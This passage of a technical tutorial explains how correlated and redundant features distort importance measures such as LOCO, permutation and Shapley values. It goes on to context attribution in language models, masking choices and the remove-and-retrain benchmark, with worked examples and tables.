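Hooker and Mentch prefer shuffling a column to dropping it because both models are then trained on the same number of columns, which makes their predictions easier to compare statistically. In a random forest, for example, each split is chosen from a random subset of the columns, so deleting one column changes how often the others are available.

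Redrawing avoids retraining the model, but the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution, which brings the same difficulties as conditional replacement. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose two versions that first transform the features towards a normal distribution. One is a conditional form of model reliance, and the other uses "knockoffs", synthetic copies of the features that preserve their correlations. They report that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

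### The part that the other features can't predict

For linear models, Hooker and Mentch prove that all three procedures measure nearly the same thing. Split feature j into the part that a linear regression predicts from the other features and a remainder δⱼ. A model trained without feature j can still use the predictable part, so it loses only βⱼδⱼ, where βⱼ is the feature's coefficient. The mean squared error therefore rises by

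βⱼ² × average of δⱼ²

If two features have variance 1 and correlation r, the remainder has variance 1 − r². At r = 0.9, that is 0.19, so each feature's score is 19% of what it would be if the features were independent. Permutation importance stays at 2βⱼ² whatever the correlation.

Redrawing gives twice the value in the formula because it compares two independent draws of the remainder. Hooker and Mentch's theorem also applies the factor of two to shuffling and refitting. That looks like a mistake, since the retrained model gives the shuffled column a weight close to zero and so makes the same errors as a model without it. The factor doesn't change how features rank within one procedure.

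Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that the match extends beyond linear models. If the model has learned the true relationship and the loss is squared error, LOCO and half the redrawing score both equal

E[ Var( f(X) given all features except xⱼ ) ]

This is how much the prediction still varies, on average, once we know every other feature. Under other losses the two scores can differ.

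The formula also covers dependence that correlation misses. Suppose x₂ is symmetric around zero, x₁ is the square of x₂, and x₁ alone determines the outcome up to noise. The two features then have zero correlation, but the formula still gives both of them zero. x₁ gets zero because x₂ determines it, and x₂ gets zero because it adds nothing once we know x₁.

Hooker and Mentch tested the procedures on ten datasets of 200 rows from their ten-feature simulation. The three procedures, and a fourth that redraws a feature and then refits, ranked the features in the same order for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, all four procedures ranked them lower than when the features were independent, whereas permutation importance had ranked them higher for forests and networks.

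Hooker and Mentch also used real data to compare permutation importance with shuffling a feature and refitting the model. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bike rentals from 14 features, then ranked the features by each measure. Many features had similar ranks under both. But temperature looked important under permutation importance and quite unimportant after refitting, probably because the dataset also records a "feels-like" temperature. They warn that an analyst who selected features by permutation importance might have kept temperature instead of the year, possibly harming later analysis.

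The refitting rank is the better guide for choosing features, because a low rank for temperature means that a forest refitted without that column loses little accuracy. The low rank doesn't show that temperature has little to do with bike rentals, because nobody removed both temperature columns together.

### What one prediction loses

We can apply the same idea to a single prediction by subtracting the refitted model's output from the original's. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, the input is (1, 1), and each model has enough data to learn the true relationship. If the expected outcome is 2x₁, the full model predicts 2. A model without x₁ estimates it from x₂ and predicts 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Removing x₁ therefore lowers the prediction by 0.2, while removing x₂ leaves it unchanged.

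| Expected outcome | Prediction without x₁ | Cost of removing x₁ | Prediction without x₂ | Cost of removing x₂ | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2x₂ | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 4x₁ − 2x₂ | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 2 |

In the third row, the outcome depends equally on both features, and together they account for the whole prediction of 2. But removing either one alone changes the prediction by only 0.1, so an analyst who looked at the features one at a time could discard both as negligible.

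The same thing happens over a whole dataset. For an outcome of x₁ + x₂, removing either feature raises the mean squared error by 0.19, while removing both raises it by 3.8. The two separate increases add up to a tenth of the joint increase. With the bank's identical counts, removing either one does not raise the error, whichever of the six formulas describes the true risk.

For a single prediction, the effect of removing a feature and refitting equals what the feature adds in the conditional Shapley calculation when it comes last. Refitting leaves out what the feature adds when it comes earlier in the order.

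### A different model from the deployed one

The main objection to refitting is that it explains a different model from the one in use. Suppose the bank has deployed model A = 2x₁, which uses only the bank's own count of missed payments, x₁. Dropping x₁ and refitting produces a model that uses the agency's count and predicts just as well, so the bank's count is assigned zero importance. But the deployed model depends entirely on that count. If the bank's file failed to load and every count was set to 0, model A would give every applicant a score of 0.

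Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, distinguish a feature's importance in the process that generates the data from its importance in one fitted model. LOCO measures the first. So refitting is acceptable when the decision at hand is itself about building another model or about the data:

- A lender deciding whether to keep paying for the agency's count wants to know how much worse its predictions would be without it. LOCO answers this directly.
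- A bank considering whether to remove a sensitive feature can retrain without it and measure the loss of accuracy. This doesn't establish that the new model is fair, since other features may carry the same information.
- A researcher choosing what to measure in the next study wants to avoid paying twice for the same information.

Refitting is the wrong tool for explaining why the bank refused an applicant, or for finding a fault in the program that did so.

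Redrawing a feature seems to avoid the objection because it keeps the deployed model, but a score of zero then has two possible causes. The other features may determine its value, as with the bank's two counts, or the model may not use it. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, the two features have a correlation of 0.9, and a lasso has produced the model 1.9x₁. Redrawing x₂ doesn't change the prediction, so x₂ scores zero, although a better model would use it.

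Conditional predictive impact, a significance test that replaces a feature with a synthetic version drawn to match the other features, has both limits. A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't show that the feature is unrelated to the outcome, or even that the model ignores it. A significant result can also mislead if the synthetic values are unrealistic, because the model's errors may then come from extrapolation.

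Refitting also adds noise that redrawing avoids, because a neural network's predictions vary with its random seed. A drop of 0.1 in one applicant's score means little if her score varies by 0.2 between seeds. The analyst should therefore train several models with and without the feature and compare the averages.

### Dividing out the correlation

The linear formula suggests an obvious correction. LOCO is βⱼ² times the variance of the remainder, so dividing by that variance gives back βⱼ². Hooker and Mentch mention this possibility, and Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend it under the name of normalised LOCO:

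normalised LOCO = LOCO / average of (xⱼ − its prediction from the other features)²

For the outcome x₁ + x₂ at a correlation of 0.9, this correction gives 0.19/0.19 = 1 for each feature. The two scores add up to 2, so they don't tell us how much of the 3.8 to assign to each feature. In a nonlinear model, the correction is only partial.

The division also magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 in LOCO grows to about 0.05 at a correlation of 0.9, and to about 0.5, half the true value, at 0.99. If the columns are identical, the formula is zero divided by zero.

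Random forests add their own bias. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated an outcome with a coefficient of 5 on one feature and −2 on each of 20 others, all equally correlated. On a scale where the right answer was 5, standard forests gave estimates that were too low and fell further as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first and then training the forest on the regression's errors largely removed the bias. This is expected when the true relationship is linear, but the extra step takes little computation and is worth trying elsewhere.

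A small LOCO score is also hard to tell from zero. The usual formula for a confidence interval breaks down as the true score approaches zero, and Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no fully satisfactory fix. They suggest widening the interval on each side by s/√n, where s is the outcome's standard deviation and n is the number of rows. If the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and the two features have a correlation of 0.99, each feature's LOCO is 0.02 and s is at least 2. With 1,000 rows, the widening alone is 0.06, so the analyst can't show that either feature matters. Getting the widening below 0.02 would take more than 10,000 rows.

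### Decorrelated LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman's other correction asks what LOCO would be if the feature were independent of the rest and the relationship with the outcome stayed the same. Write w for the feature and z for all the others. Decorrelated LOCO is

E*[ ( f(w, z) − f₀(z) )² ] / Var(w)

where E* is an average over values of w and z drawn independently of each other, and f₀(z) is the average of f(w, z) over w. For a linear model, this is again the squared coefficient.

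To estimate it, the analyst combines the feature's value from one row with the other features' values from another. With 1,000 rows there are 499,500 pairs, and nearly all of them are hybrids. In what Verdinelli and Wasserman call a "Faustian bargain", the method therefore removes the effect of correlation by bringing back the problem that refitting had solved.

Four simulations, each with 1,000 rows and averaged over 100 runs, show a strength and a weakness of decorrelated LOCO. It was the measure least affected by increasing correlation between the features. But when the outcome was 5w plus noise and another feature was 3w² plus noise, its estimate was far below the correct value of 25.

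A hybrid from that simulation shows a likely reason. When w is 2, the other feature is usually near 12, but a hybrid may combine w = 2 with a value of 0 for the other feature. Real rows where that feature is near 0 have outcomes near 0, so a tree may predict something near 0 for the hybrid instead of 10, and w then seems to matter less than it does. The two features have zero correlation, so a correlation check would not have revealed the problem.

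Verdinelli and Wasserman also considered using Shapley values to restore the credit. With squared error as the value function, a dataset-level Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores over all the smaller sets of features. They argue that Shapley values add a lot of computation and little benefit. Accurate estimates require a number of refitted models proportional to the number of rows, and a feature with many identical copies still gets a score close to zero. They prefer normalised LOCO as the simplest reliable choice, though they accept that correlation can still affect it.

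### Disentangled feature importance

Du and colleagues see the low LOCO scores as the right answer to a different question. If the aim is to select features, shared information is redundant and should get no credit. If the aim is to describe which measurements carry the signal, every feature that reflects it should get some. Their method has three steps:

1. Transform the features into new ones, z₁ to z_d, that are independent of each other.
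2. Compute the importance of each new feature. As the new features are independent, LOCO loses nothing to correlation.
3. Pass that importance back to the original features, according to how strongly each one varies with each new feature.

The formula for original feature l is

φₗ = Σⱼ E[ Var( output given all new features except zⱼ ) × (slope of xₗ with respect to zⱼ)² ]

For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the standard choice of new features gives

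x₁ = 0.847z₁ + 0.531z₂  
x₂ = 0.531z₁ + 0.847z₂

If the outcome is 2x₁, it equals 1.69z₁ + 1.06z₂, so z₁ has an importance of 1.69² = 2.87 and z₂ has 1.06² = 1.13. The squared slopes are 0.718 and 0.282, and the credits are

φ₁ = 0.718 × 2.87 + 0.282 × 1.13 = 2.38  
φ₂ = 0.282 × 2.87 + 0.718 × 1.13 = 1.62

They sum to 4, the variance of the outcome without noise. The table compares the measures on two outcomes and lists the score for x₁ before the score for x₂.

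| Measure at r = 0.9 | Outcome 2x₁ | Outcome x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.76, 0 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| Normalised LOCO | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Disentangled importance | 2.38, 1.62 | 1.90, 1.90 |
| Variance to explain | 4 | 3.8 |

With two standardised normal features and a linear outcome, the disentangled scores equal the Shapley values for explained variance. When the outcome is 2x₁, x₁ explains a variance of 4 if it is added first and a further 0.76 if it is added second, which averages 2.38. The new method's advantage in this simple case is that it trains only one prediction model.

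Du and colleagues compared the measures on an outcome of 5x₁ plus noise with ten features, where x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.8. Across 100 datasets of 2,000 rows each, LOCO and normalised LOCO scored x₁ much lower than they did at a correlation of 0.2. Decorrelated LOCO, Shapley values and the disentangled score all scored x₁ at 16 or more, but only Shapley values and the disentangled score were substantial for x₂. The test isn't quite fair to normalised LOCO, whose true value for x₁ is 25 at any correlation, because Du and colleagues estimated it with ordinary random forests, which Verdinelli and Wasserman had found to be biased downward.

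The disentangled score also depends on how the analyst constructs the independent features, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. They show that if the outcome is 2x₁ and x₂ is a copy of x₁, one natural construction gives each column the full credit of 4. With the construction in our example, each column's score instead approaches 2 as the correlation approaches 1. Both are legitimate versions of the method, so anyone comparing two published scores has to know which version produced each.

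### Reweighting the rows

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, intervene during training instead. They give each row a weight that makes one feature independent of the rest in the weighted data:

weight = P(xⱼ) / P(xⱼ given the other features)

One of their examples has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. They agree in 80% of rows, split equally between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and disagree in the other 20%, split equally between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The outcome equals x₁, but in the raw data its average is 0.2 when x₂ is 0 and 0.8 when x₂ is 1, so x₂ looks important.

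The formula gives rows where the two features agree a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and rows where they disagree a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. All four combinations of values then have equal total weight, and the average outcome is 0.5 for either value of x₂, so x₂ no longer appears to have an effect. The calculation uses only real rows.

Uneven weights make the data less informative, because a few rows count for a lot. A common measure of the effective number of rows is (Σw)²/Σw², which is 64% of the actual number in this example. For two normal features, the average squared weight becomes infinite once the correlation reaches 0.5, so a few extreme rows can dominate. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore cap the weights to keep the effective number above a chosen share of the actual number, which leaves some of the correlation in place. The method can't help when two columns are identical, because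 the data contain no rows where their values differ.

In a random forest, they recompute the weights for every candidate feature at every split. They tested this on simulated data with 100 features, where the outcome was x₁ + x₂ plus noise. An irrelevant feature, x₃, had a correlation of 0.8 with both x₁ and x₂, which had a correlation of 0.4 with each other. On its own, x₃ predicts the outcome better than either x₁ or x₂ alone.

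Each ranking received a score, with 1 meaning that all the relevant features came before the irrelevant ones. An ordinary forest scored 0.417, the same score as a ranking that puts x₃ first and the two relevant features next.

| Data | Rows | Ordinary forest | Weighted forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous features | 500 | 0.417 | 0.547 |
| Continuous features | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.656 |
| Features with three values | 500 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
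| Features with three values | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.999 |

Accuracy on new rows from the same distribution barely changed. Weighting made little difference to the ranking when the relevant features came from separate correlated groups, because the ordinary forest already ranked them almost perfectly. For neural networks with 1,000 features, where weights determine which rows go into each training batch, the largest improvement was from 0.970 to 0.983.

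Fröhlich and colleagues compared their method only with unweighted training. LOCO would have been a useful comparison, since with enough data it gives 0.2 to x₁ and x₂ and exactly zero to x₃. The weighted forest is a new model, so the objection to refitting applies to it too. A bank could deploy the weighted forest from the start, but it can't use the method to explain a model it has already trained without weights.

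### Choosing groups

When two features always agree, none of these corrections can divide credit between them without an assumption that can't be tested with the data. Removing the features together avoids dividing it. For an input of (1, 1), removing both lowers the prediction by 2 in every row of the earlier table. Hooker and Mentch call joint removal with refitting the most reliable diagnostic they know.

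The joint score contains information that the separate ones lack. For two features with variance 1, it is

β₁² + β₂² + 2rβ₁β₂

At a correlation of 0.9, each feature's separate score is 0.19 whether the outcome is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. But the joint score is 3.8 for x₁ + x₂ and 0.2 for x₁ − x₂.

The analyst still has to decide which features to group. Knowing where the columns come from is a good start. The bank's two payment counts record the same events, for example, and a "feels-like" temperature is calculated partly from the actual temperature. Correlations can suggest more candidates, as can regressions that predict each feature from the others.

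Verdinelli and Wasserman offer a procedure for a feature of particular interest. The analyst computes LOCO for that feature alone, then for the feature together with the one most correlated with it. The analyst keeps adding features in this way and plots the score against the size of the group. A steep rise when a feature is added shows that the model could still use it as a substitute for the features already removed.

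Stopping too early can be costly. Suppose three features each have a correlation of 0.95 with the other two, and the outcome is x₁ + x₂:

| Features removed | Rise in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.07 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.29 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 3.90 |

The outcome doesn't depend on x₃, but as long as x₃ remains, it can replace most of what the two relevant features provided. Removing only those two therefore reveals just 7% of their importance.

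An analyst should choose the feature groups before seeing any scores. Otherwise a company could make a sensitive feature look harmless by scoring it alone while its substitutes remain in the model, or hide it in a large group with an unremarkable name.

### Computing a group's credit

Refitting works the same way for a group as for one feature. The analyst deletes all the group's columns, trains a new model, and compares the two models' errors over the dataset or their outputs for one applicant.

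The analyst can instead explain the deployed model by replacing the whole group at once, taking all the group's values from the same real row. The bank's two records then still agree, so the pair gets the same credit in all six models.

We can also compute Shapley values for groups by treating each group as a single feature. Merging the two counts in the bank's ten-feature table halves the number of subsets, from 1,024 to 512, and each remaining subset contains either both counts or neither.

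Disentangled importance instead adds up the scores of the group's members. Du and colleagues used it to study what predicts whether HIV resists the antibody VRC01, using 611 virus samples with 832 features in 14 biological groups. The three highest-scoring groups all concerned the site where the antibody binds or the sugars attached to the virus. These groups were correlated with each other, so LOCO might have treated each as partly redundant. The summed scores show where the signal appears, but they don't predict how much accuracy a model would lose without the group.

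### A score for pairs

When no obvious groups exist, the analyst can look for pairs that stand in for each other. The iLOCO score, proposed in 2025, compares separate and joint removal:

iLOCO = LOCO for x₁ + LOCO for x₂ − LOCO for both

If the features are independent and the outcome is additive, removing both reduces performance by the sum of the separate reductions, and the score is zero. A negative score means that removing both reduces performance by more than that sum, because when only one feature is removed, the other still supplies some of the same information. A positive score usually indicates an interaction, which is lost entirely when either feature is removed.

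We can calculate the score for several outcomes with normal features:

| Outcome | Correlation | LOCO for x₁ | LOCO for x₂ | LOCO for both | iLOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 3.8 | −3.42 |
| 2x₁ | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0 | 4 | −3.24 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |

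A large negative score is a good reason to group two features, but it doesn't show that the outcome depends on both. In the third row, x₂ serves only as a substitute for x₁.

The last three rows need more careful interpretation. The outcome x₁ − x₂ has a positive score without any interaction, because it depends on the gap between the features, and a model needs both features to measure that gap. The product x₁x₂ has a score of zero at a correlation of 0.58, where the effects of interaction and redundancy cancel. So a score near zero doesn't show that two features are safe to assess separately.

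For the bank's identical counts, where half the applicants missed no payments and half missed one, the score is −1 under all six models. This correctly indicates that the records are substitutes in the data, but the score can't distinguish E from F, and neither can any other method that uses only real applicants.

Checking every pair takes a lot of computation, because 100 features form 4,950 pairs and each pair needs its own refitted model. Checking pairs can also miss larger groups. If three columns are identical, removing any two loses no information, so every pair of them scores zero.

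### What grouping gives up

The applicant can't learn from a group's credit which of her records lowered her chances. The pair's credit is 2 under both model A and model B, but correcting only the bank's count would help her under A and do nothing under B. An auditor has the same problem if a group contains both race and neighbourhood, because the purpose of the audit may be to find out how the credit divides between them.

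Strong effects within a group can also cancel. If the outcome is 10x₁ − 10x₂ and the features' correlation is 0.99, their joint score is only 2. A fault in one measurement could then shift a prediction far more than you would expect from the joint score.

Larger groups have an advantage in any ranking, because removing more features can never make the best possible model more accurate. A group of 20 weak features may outrank the strongest single one. A group that contains every feature gets credit for all of the model's performance, without showing which features contributed to it.

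Replacing a group of features in the deployed model does not guarantee realistic inputs either. Suppose the bank's table also records the amount each applicant owes in arrears. If the analyst replaces both payment counts with 0 but leaves arrears at $900, the counts are consistent with each other but not with the debt. The analyst could add arrears to the group, but arrears may be correlated with income, and income with age. At some point the analyst has to accept weaker correlations between groups, and should then test the resulting inputs as carefully as those made by changing one feature. Redrawing the whole group given the remaining features avoids these contradictions if the conditional model is good, and refitting without the group avoids them altogether.

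## Deleting words, image patches and internal components

The bank's table came with its features already defined as columns. For other kinds of data, and for a model's internal parts, the analyst first has to decide what counts as one feature. It could be a word or a passage in a text, a pixel or a patch in a photograph, or a single component or a whole layer in a neural network. The comparison then works as before and can fail in the same two ways.

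### Two passages that state the same fact

Language models often answer questions from documents in the prompt. Context attribution scores the parts of those documents by how much they contributed to the answer. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes a single passage and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls.

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the prompt contains six passages. Passages 2 and 5 both give the year as 1932, and the other four don't mention it. The model answers "1932", with these probabilities:

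| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.90 |
| All except passage 2 | 0.90 |
| All except passage 5 | 0.90 |
| All except passages 2 and 5 | 0.10 |

Leave-one-out gives passages 2 and 5 a score of zero, the same as the four irrelevant passages, but deleting 2 and 5 together lowers the probability by 0.80. The two passages are redundant, like the two counts in model E.

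A prompt with only one of the two passages is ordinary, whereas no real applicant in the bank example had records that disagreed. The zeros therefore correctly show that neither passage is necessary, and are not extrapolation errors. But it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the answer didn't come from the documents.

The model may also have learned the year in training, in which case even deleting both passages might change nothing. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) warn in *ContextCite* that a passage can support an answer and still get a low score for this reason. The analyst can check for this by asking the model the question without any documents.

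### How often documents repeat themselves

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such copies in MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDF documents. For 19.5% of 154 test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place the benchmark lists as its source. A language model annotated the copies. Two human reviewers checked a sample and found it had missed some, so the true share may be closer to 30%.

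They then tested the effect of covering the source. Each model received six pages that included both the listed source and a copy. The table shows how many of the initially correct answers stayed correct.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the listed source covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
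| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, covering the listed source left the answer correct, but covering every copy made it wrong. Covering random boxes of the same area had a much smaller effect.

The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose questions whose facts had copies. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 failed a check set in advance because too many of their answers survived removal of a fact with no known copy. In many of those cases the fact was still visible somewhere in the input, which would make the measured effect of redundancy too small.

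A system might withhold an answer if covering the cited region doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the listed source, this rule would reject 86% of the model's correct answers to questions with copies.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to find the copies automatically. They had a model write down the fact, search for other regions that might contain it, and check whether each one did. Covering every region it found reduced the share of surviving answers to 32–38% for the three smaller models. Covering every block of text that contained the key number or phrase reduced the share further, but hid three times as much area, much of it unrelated to the fact.

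Finding every copy still doesn't show which of them the model used. In the bridge example, the probabilities would be the same whether the model took the answer from passage 2, passage 5 or both.

### Deleting passages at random

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, deletes many passages at once:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal probability, and repeat this 32 times or more.
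2. Each time, compute the probability of the original answer and convert it to log-odds.
3. Fit a lasso that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were kept. Its weights are the scores.

In one example with a 98-sentence prompt, 32 random deletions were enough, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98. Using fewer deletions works when only a few sentences matter.

Even if two sentences state the same fact, the method keeps or deletes each one independently, so the columns that record which sentences were kept are correlated only by chance. The lasso therefore avoids the tie that the bank's identical counts caused.

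Redundancy still affects the scores. Suppose a fact appears in m passages and any one of them is enough. A given copy then matters only when the other m − 1 are all missing, which happens with probability 1/2^(m−1). The next table gives the resulting scores as a percentage of the effect of deleting every copy, ignoring the lasso's shrinkage.

| Copies | Leave-one-out, each copy | Random deletion, each copy | Random deletion, all copies added up | Shapley value, each copy | Variance explained by the linear fit |
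|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 75% | 33% | 43% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 31% | 20% | 16% |

A fact that appears five times therefore looks much less important than an equally influential fact that appears once, even when we add up the weights of its copies. The lasso may also shrink weights as small as 6% to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the linear fit to fail when many passages contain the same information. They suggest testing the fit on random deletions that weren't used to make it, and the last column shows why this should expose the problem.

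When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their documents, the listed source scored about a third as high as it did when the fact had no copy, and its average rank was 13.0 instead of 2.7. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source without copies, so the method had split the credit among them.

A more flexible fit can represent the redundancy directly. For the bridge, let a and b be 1 if passages 2 and 5 are in the prompt and 0 if they aren't. Then

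log-odds = −2.2 + 4.4a + 4.4b − 4.4ab

matches all four probabilities, and the negative last term shows that the passages substitute for each other. The difficulty is the number of possible terms, since 128 sentences form 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples. *SPEX* (2025) fits such interactions from random deletions by assuming that very few of them matter. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that people had marked as relevant.

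### What duplicates should get

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the leave-one-out scores with far fewer runs of the model. If the output responds smoothly enough to partial deletions, the number of runs depends on the required accuracy, not the length of the prompt. This makes the method practical for long prompts, but even the exact scores would be zero for both bridge passages.

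Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, treat zero as the right score for each of two exact duplicates. Their method, RISE, scores a passage by how much information it adds about the output beyond the rest of the prompt, so nobody can make a claim look better supported by repeating it.

In Sengupta and colleagues' own illustration, two people give the same directions to a café, and the researchers want the first to get the credit and the second almost none. The formula gives both zero because it treats them identically. The researchers also state that adding a redundant passage leaves the scores of the original passages unchanged, but duplicating a passage that has a positive score reduces that score to zero. Someone using RISE to shorten a prompt should therefore delete one passage at a time and recompute the scores,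 since deleting every passage with a zero score could remove every copy of a fact.

*MaxShapley* (2025) divides the credit among sources instead. It splits an answer into key points, rates how well each source supports each point, and values a set of sources by its best rating for each point. It then uses Shapley values to divide the total. If two sources support a point with ratings of 0.9 and 0.6, they get credit of 0.6 and 0.3, and equally good sources get equal shares. A publisher with ten identical pages could therefore collect ten of eleven equal shares, unless the search system removes duplicates first. A high rating also doesn't establish that the model used a source, only that the source supports the answer.

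### What to put in place of a deleted item

Removing one of the bridge passages left a normal prompt, but smaller deletions often don't. The common choices each depart from the training data in their own way:

- Removing a word closes the gap and may change the meaning. "The film was not good" becomes "The film was good". Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example with whole sentences: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" means John.
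- A mask marker keeps the word's position, but the model may never have learned what to do with the marker in this task.
- An attention mask leaves the word in place and stops the model from passing its information to other words. The text then has a gap that ordinary text doesn't have.
- A zero vector replaces the list of numbers that represents the word. A list of zeros usually corresponds to no word at all.
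- A grey patch in a photograph hides the object but adds sharp edges and a flat area.
- A generative model fills in something plausible. It may complete "The film was" with "terrible", which adds new evidence, or paint a missing wheel back onto a car because the rest of the car is visible.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to unrealistic inputs because the size of the change in output depends on things that nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They disagree with the common objection that we can't tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was strange. They argue that this isn't ambiguous for a single trained model, since replacing the words changed the output.

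They imagine training BERT, a language model, to label single words as positive or negative. Masking replaces the word with a marker, so each word's credit is the model's output for the word minus its output for the marker. No training example contained the marker, so the output for it depends largely on the starting weights and settings. Suppose that output is 0.5 with one random seed and 0.9 with another. A word that both models rate as 0.95 positive then gets a credit of 0.45 from the first and 0.05 from the second.

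To compare replacement rules, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, ten times each on two tasks. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of sentences and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of each text at random, using the same positions for every rule. Accuracy fell least with the attention mask and the mask marker. Zero vectors were up to 10 points worse than the marker, and removing the words was up to 5 points worse than the attention mask. Replacing words with a generative model's output was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

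Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that an input is less familiar to the model. That is reasonable for markers and zero vectors. With generated words, accuracy could also have fallen because the new words were evidence for the wrong label.

### Training on masked text

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on masked text as well. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label but with 50% to 95% of the words masked. Across six datasets, this reduced accuracy on normal text by only 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement rule made almost no difference.

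On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing those words lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary models but by only 32 in models trained on masked text. They take this as evidence that the 56-point drop was inflated by inputs unlike those the ordinary models were trained on.

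Masked training also changes what the comparison measures. The best output for a masked text is the probability of the label given the remaining words, which is the kind of average that conditional replacement estimates. The credits therefore move towards measuring how much information each word gives about the label, rather than how the original model uses it. A model trained on fragments also does better if it uses every redundant cue, so deleting one cue may change its output even less than before. Unless the developer deploys the newly trained model, the explanations describe a different model from the one in use. Hase and colleagues add that they can't guarantee the training removes the influence of the random seed.

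### The remove-and-retrain test

Retraining can also test an attribution method. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this procedure for images:

1. Use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
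3. Train new networks from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. The experiment used three datasets: ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs of many kinds of object), Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds). Each result is an average over five networks trained for one ranking at one level of removal.

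The comparison with random rankings shows why they retrained. An ordinary ImageNet network was 76.7% accurate on intact images. When a random 90% of pixels were replaced with flat grey, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information. The retrained networks had learned to deal with grey pixels, so their loss of 13 points reflects missing information, at least for this kind of network. Retraining recovered the other 63 points, partly by making the grey pixels familiar and partly by letting the network rely more on the pixels that remained.

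The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks after removal of the top 90% of pixels, so lower numbers indicate better rankings.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector that ignores the model | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
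| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to gradients | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Three popular methods did worse than random. Sara Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level of removal, but in their own results guided backpropagation did slightly better than random at 10% removal. The two successful methods compute gradients for many noisy copies of the image. One averages the squared gradients, and the other takes their variance.

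The test's main weakness is that a retrained network can use whatever correlated features remain, just as the bank's refitted model could use the agency's count. A correct ranking of the bank's two counts would therefore score no higher than the reverse ranking. Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the last redundant feature is removed. They recommend testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop.

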